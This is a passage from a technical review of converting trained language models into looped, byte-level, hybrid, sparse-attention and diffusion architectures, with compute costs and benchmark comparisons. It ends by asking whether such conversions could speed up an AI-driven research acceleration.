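Repetition makes training more expensive. To limit the cost, they passed errors back through only the last eight repetitions, so the earlier ones need two operations per weight instead of six. With an average of four repetitions, the model runs 4 + 4 × 8 + 4 = 40 layers per token, or 1.8 times the training compute of the original 22. With 32 repetitions, the factor is about 6:

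$$\frac{6\,(4+8\times8+4)+2\,(24\times8)}{6\times22}=\frac{816}{132}\approx 6.2$$

They reduced the average cost by starting with few repetitions and adding more during training.

Removing layers damaged the model, and training it immediately on a math-rich mixture left it worse than the original design on ARC-Challenge. Training first on 26 billion tokens of ordinary educational web text repaired most of the damage. The table shows the result after another 26 billion tokens of the math-rich mixture. The baseline is TinyLlama with its original layers, trained on the same data.

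| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layers, trained further | 36.5% | 44.4% | 45.2% | 12.8% |
| Looped, one repetition | 31.6% | 36.2% | 26.5% | 9.7% |
| Looped, 32 repetitions | 37.7% | 44.8% | 51.2% | 14.2% |

The looped model gained six points on GSM8K and roughly matched the baseline elsewhere. Its lead on MATH isn't reliable, because the original design scored 14.4% without the first phase. The looped model also needs to run 264 layers per token to get these scores, 12 times as many as TinyLlama. The conversion therefore lets a model with fewer weights use extra computation to answer some problems better.

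The conversion used 52 billion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for TinyLlama's original training. Each token took more compute, so the conversion used about 3% of the original training compute. In a separate test of the benefit of inherited weights, a looped model built from Llama-3.2-1B layers stayed well ahead of one with random initial weights throughout 120 billion tokens of training. McLeish and colleagues estimate that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

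*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) avoids the initial damage by arranging the layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct so that a single pass leaves the original computation intact. It adds a small trainable connection for later passes. Training on the intermediate steps of a problem taught the model to carry out one step per loop. The model kept 70% accuracy up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the number it had trained on. Training only 6 million parameters gave 83.8% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for training 180 million. This shows that a few new weights can add a loop to a small model for a specific task, but not for reasoning in general.

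### From word pieces to bytes

A model that reads word pieces has no direct view of spelling, because its input for a whole word may be a single vector. Reading bytes, the 256 basic units of stored text, solves this but makes the text more than four times as long. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, kept the transformer from Ai2's Olmo 3 7B and built a new input and output around it:

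1. An embedding table turns each byte into a vector. The model adds the old embedding of the longest word piece that ends at that byte.
2. A small encoder with one recurrent mLSTM layer mixes information between neighbouring bytes.
3. A boundary predictor groups the bytes into patches, which at first imitate the old word pieces.
4. The old transformer processes one vector per patch.
5. A decoder with four mLSTM layers turns the results into predictions for each byte.

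The old output head disappears. In all, Bolmo has about 330 million more parameters than Olmo 3, an increase of 4.5%.

Grouping the bytes is hard because where a tokenizer ends a piece depends on the text that follows. It may treat "flower" as a complete piece in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers". Earlier byte models had to decide where a patch ended without looking ahead. When reading a prompt, Bolmo's predictor looks one byte ahead, which is enough to reproduce over 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. During generation, that next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there.

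In the first training stage, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the transformer and taught the new parts to behave like the old ones, using 9.8 billion tokens. The encoder learned to produce patch vectors that had the same effect as the old embeddings after four transformer layers. The decoder learned to give each patch the same probability as the old model gave the corresponding token. For the token "cat", that means

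$$p_{\text{old}}(\text{cat})=p(\text{c})\;p(\text{a}\mid\text{c})\;p(\text{t, end of patch}\mid\text{ca})$$

with every probability also depending on the earlier text. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pre-training run.

| Group of tests | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| Programming | 39.5% | 40.7% |
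| Mathematics | 55.3% | 48.9% |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Open questions | 72.4% | 70.9% |

Bolmo clearly improved at character tasks, but not only because it reads bytes. Three byte models trained from scratch by other groups scored between 47% and 49% on the same tests, below Olmo 3. Bolmo's training data also included 75 million tokens of synthetic character exercises. Byte input probably does help, though, because Olmo 3 remained behind even after further training on the same data. Bolmo's small lead in programming comes from tests that allow 16 attempts. On the first attempt at HumanEval, it solved 40.6% of the problems and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's loss on other tests to further training in general, not to the switch from tokens to bytes.

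Bolmo is slower than Olmo 3 when its patches are about as long as word pieces, and becomes faster at around 6.6 bytes per patch. Developers can lengthen the patches with further training, but this lowers accuracy somewhat.

Converting Olmo 3 into Bolmo changed the transformer so little that Bolmo could also use Olmo 3's later training. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the base Olmo 3's weights from those of a version further trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to Bolmo's transformer. This raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training. The instruction-trained Olmo 3 scored 66.9%.

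### How far the old weights reach

The number of weights that carry over is a poor guide to how much training a conversion needs. The token counts below come from particular projects and aren't minimums. The first two rows give the range for some of the attention conversions that needed the least training and for large upcycled models.

| New design | Old weights kept | New parts | Further training, in tokens |
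|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent or hybrid | All outside attention; attention matrices as starting weights | Gates and other parts of the recurrent layers | 0.35–3 billion |
| Mixture of experts | All or most, in several copies | Router | 1–5 trillion |
| Diffusion | All | None, apart from training the mask token's embedding | 25 billion to over 100 billion |
| Looped | 16 of 22 layers in TinyLlama | Small layer at the start of the loop | 52 billion |
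| Bytes | Whole transformer stack and input embeddings | Encoder, decoder, boundary predictor | 49 billion |

Converting a model to diffusion keeps every weight, yet it took at least eight times as many training tokens as the attention conversions. A likely reason is that a recurrent layer has an exact target to learn from, the output of the attention layer it replaces. Bolmo's encoder and decoder also have such targets, which is why they could learn while the transformer stayed frozen. A diffusion model has to predict words from what comes after them, which no layer of the original model did. The second pass through a loop also has no counterpart in the original model.

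All five designs keep most of the feed-forward layers, and each layer still adds its output to a shared vector. Developers have changed the order in which the model generates text, its depth and its input units while keeping most of what it had learned. The evidence is uneven in scale, with diffusion conversions at 100 billion parameters, byte conversions at 7 billion and looped ones at about 1 billion.

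## Conversions of very large models

The largest recurrent conversion described so far has 72 billion parameters. The academic project LoLCATs converted a larger model, replacing the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with linear attention in 454 GPU hours, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026). But the project's only long-text test, finding a passkey in 8,000 tokens, used the 8-billion-parameter version, which failed unless the conversion had used data from that task.

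The largest documented conversion comes from Ant Group, whose diffusion models appeared in the previous section. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant upgraded its Ling 2.0 base model to a hybrid "instead of training from scratch". The main version has a trillion parameters, and a smaller one, flash, has 104 billion.

### What Ant changed

Ling 2.0 is a mixture of experts with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. According to Ant's model card, *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, the converted model has seven Lightning Attention layers for every layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA). Ten of the 80 layers therefore still use softmax attention. The conversion did not change the number or size of the experts.

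MLA is a form of softmax attention with a smaller cache. It stores one short vector *c* per token and computes the keys and values of every head *h* from it:

$$c_t=W x_t,\qquad k_t^{(h)}=U_h c_t,\qquad v_t^{(h)}=V_h c_t$$

*TransMLA* (2025) proves that any GQA model can be rewritten as an equivalent MLA model. If *c* contains the shared keys and values that GQA already stores, the matrices *U* and *V* only need to select the part that belongs to each head. This exact conversion saves no memory. Making *c* shorter does save memory, but the new layer then only approximates the old one.

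Conversion shrinks the flash model's cache to about a sixteenth of its original size. *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Ant report on hybrids built from the same base models, lists four key-value heads for this size. With heads of width 128, GQA stores 2 × 4 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. The MLA vector in *Ling-2.6-flash-base* has 512, apart from a small part for position. Over the whole model, the cache falls from 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 numbers per token to 4 × 512 = 2,048. Reducing the number of attention layers from 32 to 4 accounts for a factor of eight, and MLA accounts for a factor of two.

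### The five stages

Ant's model cards list five stages of migration:

1. Replace most of the GQA layers with Lightning Attention.
2. Run a warmup for the new linear layers.
3. Turn the remaining GQA layers into MLA.
4. Run a second warmup, this time for the MLA layers.
5. Continue pre-training in full.

The cards don't describe what each stage trains, but Ant's earlier work gives some detail about the first. When Han and colleagues built their hybrids, they copied the attention weights in the usual way, with separate keys and values for every head, and initialized the output gates randomly. BestHub's *Ling‑2.5‑1T*, a summary on a developer site, describes the third stage as an approximation that also required adapting the normalization and position encoding. Each conversion has its own warmup, presumably so that the model can recover from one change before the next.

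Ant had already made the switch in the previous release, whose *Ling-2.5-1T* card describes the same 7:1 design. Ant Ling's *Ling-2.6-flash Release* (2026) confirms that Ling 2.6 flash kept it. BestHub adds that active parameters rose from 51 billion to 63 billion. The linear layers probably explain most of the increase, because they have an extra gate and no longer share keys and values between heads. At a width of 8,192, a full gate matrix has 67 million weights, so 70 of them alone would add 4.7 billion.

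### What the migration cost

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling 2.0 report, gives 20 trillion tokens of general pre-training for the original model. The usual rule then gives

$$6\times 51\cdot10^{9}\times 20\cdot10^{12}\approx 6.1\cdot10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

A further 750 billion tokens of mid-training, which extended the context and added worked reasoning, raise this by less than 4%. The Ling 2.6 programme used about 9.6 trillion tokens for migration, continued pre-training and mid-training:

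$$6\times 63\cdot10^{9}\times 9.6\cdot10^{12}\approx 3.6\cdot10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

The cards don't break down the 9.6 trillion tokens by stage. BestHub reports 9 trillion tokens of continued pre-training for Ling 2.5. If this was part of the same programme, as the shared architecture suggests, migration and mid-training together used about 600 billion. The table uses an unconfirmed working figure of 400 billion for the migration.

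| Training | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 2.0, general pre-training | 51 billion | 20 trillion | 6.1 · 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Migration, if it took 400 billion tokens | 63 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.5 · 10²³ | 2.5% |
| Whole Ling 2.6 programme | 63 billion | 9.6 trillion | 3.6 · 10²⁴ | 59% |

Even if the migration took all 600 billion tokens, its share would be under 4%. On these figures, new training made up more than nine tenths of the programme. However, the long continued pre-training probably also repaired damage left by the warmups, so the 2.5% is closer to a minimum for the change of architecture.

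The two runs together use about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission wants developers to count the compute behind reused weights, so a conversion like this can bring a model to the threshold even though neither run reaches it alone.

Token counts also leave out engineering work. A talk abstract, Ant Group's *Scaling Hybrid Linear Attention Architecture to Trillion-Scale*, lists methods for keeping linear attention stable and for distributing very long texts across many chips. Han and colleagues explain that rounding errors accumulate in a recurrent state because it adds up contributions from every token, so it needs 32-bit numbers where an ordinary cache can use 16-bit ones. Small differences between the training software and the software that generates text can also build up from layer to layer. In extreme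 cases, one program gave a token a probability of 0 and the other gave it 1, which disrupts reinforcement learning.

### Before and after

Ant's cards compare the base models on 15 tests. The table shows some of them, and its last row gives the average of all 15.

| Test | Ling 2.0, 1T | Ling 2.6, 1T | Ling 2.0, flash | Ling 2.6, flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.0 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | 67.8 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
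| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.9 | 45.5 | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.9 | 38.3 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 64.5 | 76.8 | 49.4 | 63.5 |
| OmniMath (competition mathematics) | 33.6 | 38.7 | 28.3 | 29.9 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 83.5 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 42.7 | 44.6 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long texts) | 30.0 | 43.5 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
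| Average of all 15 | 59.6 | 64.7 | 55.0 | 57.6 |

The trillion-parameter model improved on every test except MMLU-Pro, where it fell from 67.91 to 67.79. That is a difference of about 14 questions out of 12,000, which could easily be due to chance. The flash model fell by four problems out of 164 on HumanEval-Plus and very slightly on BIRD-SQL.

More than half of the larger model's total gain comes from three tests, the two sets of factual questions and LongBench v2. The new training data targeted factual knowledge and long texts, so it is a more likely cause of these gains than the new layers. The flat MMLU-Pro score is harder to interpret because Ling 2.6 had almost 50% more training than its predecessor. An unconverted Ling 2.0 with the same extra training might have improved on that test. Ant hasn't published that comparison, so gains from the extra training could be masking a small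 loss from the conversion.

The finished chat model isn't at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Ling-2.6-1T* reports a score of 17 on the benchmarking firm's Intelligence Index, above the median of 12 for comparable models. Ling 2.6 is therefore evidence that conversion works at a trillion parameters, but not that it preserves the abilities of the best models.

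### The price of the architecture alone

An Amazon team ran the missing comparison on smaller models. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, converted half of the attention layers in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B into recurrent layers. They also gave the unconverted models the same reasoning training as the hybrids. This splits the change in score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{63.0-59.2}_{\text{hybrid}-\text{original}}=\underbrace{(64.1-59.2)}_{\text{new data}}+\underbrace{(63.0-64.1)}_{\text{new architecture}}=4.9-1.1$$

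These results are for the 32-billion-parameter models, averaged over eight tests of reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. The hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than the original because of the new data, even though the new architecture lowered the score by about one point. At 8 billion parameters, the new data added 2.1 points and the new architecture took away 0.6.

The losses were largest in calling software functions, where the 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 66.3 on one test and the retrained transformer scored 69.3. The size of the loss also depended on the type of recurrent layer. The 0.6-point loss was for Gated KalmaNet, which repeatedly solves a small regression problem to determine what its state should hold. With Gated DeltaNet, the loss was 2.3 points, enough to cancel the benefit of the new data.

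Han and colleagues' Ring-linear models allow a rougher version of this comparison at 104 billion parameters. Han and colleagues started from Ling 2.0 flash, which had been trained on 20 trillion tokens, converted seven of every eight attention layers to Lightning Attention, and kept GQA in the rest. They then trained the model on another trillion tokens from the same corpus. The converted base model recovered more than 98% of the original's performance in most categories, with slight losses in reasoning and professional knowledge that they suspect come from forgetting during the extra training.

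After reasoning training, the hybrid scored lower than Ant's softmax model of the same size on 13 of 17 tests, usually by less than a point. The two averages are almost identical only because the hybrid gained 5.8 points on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. Without DROP, the hybrid's average is 0.4 points lower. The two models may have had somewhat different reasoning training, so the exact figure is not very reliable. It is consistent with the Amazon result, though, and comes from a model with much less softmax attention.

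Ant's hybrid scored 86.5% on AIME 2025, against 87.0% for the softmax model, while OPAL's AIME losses were large after 3 billion tokens of training. Ant used over 300 times as many tokens as OPAL and also trained the hybrid with reinforcement learning on its own long answers.

### Which layers resist conversion

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why some layers are harder to convert than others. Take *M*, the table of attention weights that MOHAWK's first stage matches, for one head and one text of *T* tokens. Now cut the text after token *k*. The block of the table with rows after *k* and columns up to *k* describes everything that the later tokens take from the earlier ones. A recurrent layer has to pass all of it through its state, so the smallest sufficient state size is the largest rank of any such block:

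$$n_{\min}=\max_{k}\ \operatorname{rank}\bigl(M_{k+1:T,\;1:k}\bigr)$$

The rank of the block is its number of linearly independent rows. If a head always averages all earlier tokens, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the rank is 1 and one running total is enough. If a hundred later tokens each copy a different earlier token, the rank is 100.

For any single text, some recurrent layer of this size reproduces the table exactly, and no smaller one can. But the required size can be as large as the text, and a real layer must use the same weights for every text. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a conversion will work, though it suggests keeping softmax attention where the rank is high.

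Measuring the rank directly is impractical, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues restrict one layer at a time to the latest 2,048 tokens, which limits its rank to at most 2,048, and measure how much the model's scores on long texts fall. The most sensitive layers were in the middle of Qwen3-8B and further towards the end of Qwen3-32B. Restricting early layers hardly lowered either model's scores.

Hybrids that kept the most sensitive half of the attention layers retained 82% of an equally trained transformer's score on texts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 52% for hybrids that kept evenly spaced layers. On exact recall, the figures were 89% and 41%. Even spacing did badly although half of the layers still had full attention, twice the share in most of the hybrids described earlier.

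In the same study, hybrids with recurrent layers beat an equally trained hybrid with sliding windows by at least 5.5% on long texts, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one, in which OPAL compared its trained hybrid only with an untrained window. But the training was off-policy and half of the layers kept full attention, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over sliding windows for models with fewer full-attention layers.

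### MiniCPM-SALA

*MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), from the MiniCPM Team, describes in unusual detail the kind of conversion that companies do. The team started from a MiniCPM-4.0 checkpoint trained on 7 trillion tokens and converted it into a 9-billion-parameter hybrid. Three quarters of the hybrid's layers use Lightning Attention, and the rest use sparse attention, which stores every token but reads only some of them.

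| Stage | Tokens | Length of each text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion, training only the new linear layers | 1.3 billion | 512 tokens |
| General training of the whole model | 315 billion | 4,000 tokens |
| Training with a falling learning rate and better data | 1,007 billion | 4,000 tokens |
| Long texts | 216 billion | 32,000 to 520,000 tokens |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and reasoning | 418 billion | 64,000 to 140,000 tokens |

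The conversion itself used HALO, the academic procedure from Chen and colleagues, without its last step. It took less than a thousandth of the 2 trillion tokens. The next 315 billion tokens were meant to make the new layers work with the old ones, so they arguably also count as training needed for the new architecture. Most of the later training would be part of finishing any modern model.

The team puts the saving at about 75%, because the conversion used 2 trillion tokens and training MiniCPM-4.0 took 8 trillion. That figure leaves out the 7 trillion tokens used to train the starting checkpoint. With those included, the hybrid took 9 trillion tokens, one trillion more than MiniCPM-4.0, so the saving applies only to developers who already have the checkpoint.

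The hybrid averaged 76.5 on ten standard tests, compared with 76.1 for MiniCPM-4.1, a later transformer from the same team. It did better in programming and competition mathematics but scored 67.0 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.7 for MiniCPM-4.1. The two models were trained differently, so the conversion may not have caused either difference. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 89.4 and Qwen3-8B scored 71.7. At 256,000 tokens, the hybrid generated text up to 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-8B.

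### Sparse attention without recurrence

DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, is a milder conversion of a larger model. It keeps the whole KV cache and adds a small indexer to each layer, which scores the earlier tokens using little compute. Attention then compares the current token only with the 2,048 that score highest. DeepSeek says it first trained the indexer to imitate the existing attention on about 2 billion tokens, with everything else frozen, and then trained the whole 671-billion-parameter model on about 944 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of the change, it matched the training of the earlier V3.1-Terminus as closely as it could. Both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro.

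This approach avoids the problem of a fixed-size state, since no token is ever discarded. In return, it reduces computation but not memory.

A model that is already a hybrid may not need any training for this step. Batista and colleagues limited what the remaining attention layers attend to, without changing any weights. Finding a suitable limit for each layer took 58 GPU hours for a 397-billion-parameter model. That model then generated text about twice as fast at 256,000 tokens, and its average accuracy on long-text tests of up to 64,000 tokens stayed within half a point of the original's.

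### Why companies use so many tokens

The table compares further training with the tokens used to train the original model. For Ring-linear, it leaves out the later mid-training.

| Conversion | Total parameters | Further training, in tokens | Share of original | What was kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | 8 billion | under 150 billion | under 0.5% | 56.8 on reasoning tests, against 57.4 for a transformer with the same reasoning training |
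| MiniCPM-SALA | 9 billion | 2 trillion | 25% | Average level with MiniCPM-4.1, lower MMLU-Pro, longer texts |
| Ring-linear, mini | 16 billion | 600 billion | 3% | Over 98% of original scores in most categories |
| Ring-linear, flash | 104 billion | 1 trillion | 5% | Over 98% of original scores in most categories |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671 billion | 946 billion | 6% | MMLU-Pro unchanged |
| Ling 2.6 | 1 trillion | 9.6 trillion | 48% | Average of 15 tests up from 59.6 to 64.7 |

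RADLADS, by contrast, converted a 72-billion-parameter model with at most 700 million tokens, for under $2,000. Much of the gap comes from different aims. Academic groups want to show that a cheap recipe restores most of a model's scores, while companies want to release a model better than their last one, so their totals also include training on new data and longer texts.

But new data can't explain why Ring-linear used a trillion tokens, since they came from the original corpus and served mainly to restore what the model could already do. Part of the reason is probably that recovering the last few per cent of performance takes a lot of training. RADLADS accepted a drop of six points on MMLU, which would be hard to justify in a product. Han and colleagues also appear to have used ordinary next-token prediction instead of distillation. The correct next token conveys much less information than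 a teacher's full distribution, so a model trained this way needs more text to learn the same thing, though it doesn't need a second large model running alongside it.

Ant and the MiniCPM Team both converted their checkpoints before the last stages of training. Those stages had to happen anyway, so the converted models could recover during them with little extra training. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have that option, and usually doesn't have the original training data either.

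### Designing the hybrid from the start

Other large hybrids didn't begin as transformers. Batista and colleagues list Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose mix of layers was fixed during pre-training. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is almost three times the size of Ling 2.6. According to a reference in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, with 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of MLA.

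Developers pre-training a new model anyway have little reason to train a transformer and then convert it. In Han and colleagues' scaling experiments, hybrids reached a lower loss than pure softmax models with the same compute. Training the hybrid directly also avoids the warmups and any degradation from the conversion. Kimi K3 is far larger than its trillion-parameter predecessor, Kimi K2, so most of its weights would have been new even if it had been converted from K2.

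Conversion makes more sense for a company that has a recent, expensive base model and wants to use a new design before its next full training run. Ant was in that position when its experiments favoured hybrids, because it had already trained Ling 2.0 on 20 trillion tokens. The choices of Moonshot and Alibaba suggest that large developers treat conversion more as a way to update an existing model than as a substitute for pre-training. This is an inference from a few releases, since companies rarely publish the alternatives they rejected.

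## Whether conversion could bring a sudden and cheap jump in capability

Companies have so far used conversion to update models they already had. A bolder idea is that someone could discover a much better architecture and bring it to the frontier within days, by converting a frontier model instead of training a new one. The argument goes like this:

1. A frontier model's weights hold the result of a huge amount of compute, and that compute is a sunk cost.
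2. For a small fraction of that compute, a developer can move the weights into a better architecture.
3. The new architecture therefore reaches the frontier without the wait for a full training run.

If all of this holds, one good idea about architecture could make the best models much more capable, suddenly and at little expense.

### Testing the argument

A trained transformer's weights hold most of what training produced, as conversions to recurrent layers, diffusion and byte-level input all show. They store what the old architecture learned rather than the compute spent training it, so if a better architecture would have learned more from the same text, conversion can't extract that extra knowledge from them.

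Transferring weights has worked only between similar architectures. The conversions described so far keep most of the feed-forward layers, along with the shared vector to which each layer adds its output. Some newer designs change even that vector. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a hybrid that replaces the plain sum with a learned weighting of the outputs of earlier layers. A developer could presumably set the weighting to imitate the sum at first, much as Moudgil and colleagues started Mamba's gates in a neutral position. Such starting settings get harder to find as designs differ more from the transformer. AliceAI's general pre-training was a full-length run of 17.5 trillion tokens.

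Copying weights doesn't reliably avoid a long training run either. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the language model Solar Open 2 started with the compatible core of its predecessor's weights and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens, 1.5 times as many as MiniCPM-4.0 used in its entire training. Low-compute academic conversions avoid such runs, but they lose accuracy on long answers, which matter most for frontier models.

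Even an instant and perfect conversion wouldn't make a model more capable unless the new architecture added something of its own, because distillation aims only to match the teacher. Converted models have improved on their predecessors, but after a lot of new training. The news site Noqta's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ling-2.6-1T, a Trillion-Parameter Model Built for Agents* reports that the model gained 15 points over Ling-1T on the Artificial Analysis index after training on 9.6 trillion more tokens and extensive post-training.

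### What a better architecture can add

A new architecture can be cheaper to run, let developers spend the savings on more capability, or learn more from each token of data. Training it to imitate a teacher model provides only the lower running cost in full.

The recurrent and hybrid conversions were meant to lower the cost of running a model, while its level of ability was set by the teacher. Reported speedups for hybrids range from about 1.6 to 3.5 times at lengths of 256,000 tokens or more. According to Ant's model card for *Ling-2.5-1T*, the advantage grows as the model generates more text. The gain is small for short answers.

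A developer can spend the savings on longer reasoning, on more attempts at each problem, or on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Imitation supplies only the starting point for this. Writing the answers is often the expensive part of reinforcement learning. If it takes a share *g* of the cost and becomes *s* times cheaper, the same budget buys more training by a factor of

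$$\frac{1}{(1-g)+g/s}$$

If generating text accounts for 80% of the cost of reinforcement learning (*g* = 0.8, an illustrative figure), halving the cost of generation allows 1.7 times as much reinforcement learning on the same budget, and cutting it to a tenth allows 3.6 times as much. The factor cannot exceed five, because the other 20% of the cost remains.

Ant Group has used its hybrids in this way. Li and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning on programming, search and tool use for Ring 2.6, the reasoning version of the converted model. Ant announced in February 2026 that the previous version, Ring-2.5-1T, had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. So a converted trillion-parameter model can reason at a high level, but without an unconverted model given the same training, we can't tell how much the hybrid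 architecture contributed to the score.

Faster learning is the gain that would matter most for a jump, and conversion helps least with it. Suppose the new architecture learns *k* times as much from each token as the old one, and the old model was trained on *D* tokens. From scratch, the new architecture would need *D* tokens to reach a level that would take the old one *kD*. A perfectly converted model starts with the equivalent of *D* old tokens, and each further token counts *k* times. To reach the same level, it needs *D*₂ further tokens, where

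$$D+k\,D_2=k\,D\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_2=\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)D$$

A converted model needs a third of a full training run to match one trained from scratch if *k* is 1.5, half a run if *k* is 2, and nine tenths if *k* is 10. The old weights save less training when the new architecture learns better. This calculation overstates the benefit of conversion because it assumes that a converted model learns as fast as one trained from scratch. Upcycled mixtures learned more slowly, which is why a mixture trained from scratch could overtake them.

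### What cheaper generation buys

How much ability can a lower running cost buy? Ideally, one would read this off a curve of accuracy against length of reasoning, but no group appears to have published one for a converted model. The nearest substitute is Raje and colleagues' results for repeated attempts at AIME 2024. Their hybrid made from Qwen3-4B solved 52.5% of the problems in one attempt, and 80.0% if any of eight attempts counted. Eight attempts are three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 9.2 points on average:

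$$A(n)\approx 52.5+9.2\,\log_2 n$$

A model that costs half as much per answer can make two attempts for the same money, and one that costs a tenth as much can make ten. The table applies this to both of Raje and colleagues' student models. The last column does the same for the unconverted Qwen3-4B (73.8% in one attempt, 86.7% in eight), as if conversion had made it cheaper without any loss of accuracy. The figures for eight attempts are measured, and those for the other multiples are estimates.

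| Cut in running cost | Student of Qwen3-4B | Student of MiMo-7B-RL | Qwen3-4B, lossless conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 65.4% | 73.8% |
| 2 times | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| 4 times | 71% | 77% | 82% |
| 8 times | 80.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| 10 times | 83% | 85% | 88% |

The unconverted MiMo model scores 73.3% in one attempt. The Qwen student needs roughly a fivefold cut in cost just to match one attempt by its original, and the MiMo student needs a cut of about 2.5 times. Smaller savings offset only part of the performance lost in conversion. A lossless conversion would gain about four points from a twofold cut in cost and 14 from a tenfold cut.

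Those gains are useful but limited, and the estimates are somewhat generous. Counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds requires a way to recognize the right answer, which formal proofs and many programming tasks provide but most other work doesn't. The long-text speedups also don't fully apply to AIME solutions, which run to around 10,000 tokens. Anyone willing to pay ten times as much could already have made ten attempts with the old model. For a frontier developer that already spends heavily on its hardest problems, a cost cut does more to make existing abilities widely affordable than to create new ones.

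Cheap running costs could still matter a great deal if the models' main job were to improve AI.

### Does retraining slow an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, discusses how the wait for new training runs might slow a "software intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI has taken over all AI research, and progress accelerates because better software yields better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. If every generation needs months of training, this feedback might be slow however quickly the ideas arrive.

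The note first gives a simple analysis based on a standard economic model of technological progress, in which ideas get harder to find. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If retraining is necessary, developers must also use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

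A second calculation starts from a less gradual situation. It assumes that the first AI able to do all AI research took 10²⁹ operations and 100 days to train, and that algorithms are by then doubling in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times today's pace. Once that AI exists, half of the training compute goes into finding better algorithms and half into training the model further. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes into research, and every discovery takes effect immediately.

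The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite capability. Forethought treats that point as the end of the explosion because in reality some other limit would apply first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
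| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the main case, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16 because the first training run is so large. With unchanged algorithms, half of the compute would need 200 days to add as much training as the original 100-day run, so the early improvements barely change the total.

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than 10 months, unless training runs have become much shorter by then or there are large improvements in running cost and post-training, which its model leaves out. The model's exact numbers deserve little weight. Forethought calls the note rough, and the note gives two different figures for the growth in effective training compute after 200 days, 13-fold in a table and 100-fold in the text.

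Conversion fits into this model in two places. The first is an assumption in the 16-month version, which keeps all the original training and adds new training to the total, with new training counting for more as algorithms improve. Keeping the original training is reasonable if the improvement is better data or a better optimizer, which can be applied to an already trained model. If the improvement is a new architecture, the old training keeps its value only if someone can convert the trained model. Ege Erdil built another version in which each new model must start from scratch, which is the appropriate assumption if conversion fails.

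Conversion could also reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, a gain that the toy model omits. If a converted model needed a third as much compute, the same chips could run three times as many researchers. At the start of the toy model, half of the compute doubles the total stock of software research in about 60 days. With three times as many researchers, that could fall to about 20 days, provided that research depends on the number of researchers and not on the compute left for experiments. This large speedup would happen only once. To keep speeding up research, developers would repeatedly need new architectures with similar savings.

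The conversion itself could be quick. If the original training run took 100 days, a conversion that used 2.5% as much compute, the rough estimate for Ling's migration, would take two and a half days on the same hardware. The entire Ling 2.6 programme, at 59%, would take about two months.

Still, conversion couldn't turn the 16 months into 5. The 5-month version requires every discovery to work immediately, but discoveries that make models learn faster help only through further training. How far conversion shortens the 16 months depends on how many of the important discoveries reduce running cost rather than improve learning. Forethought's note doesn't estimate this split, and people have mostly converted models to reduce running cost, so the conversions so far can't show it either.

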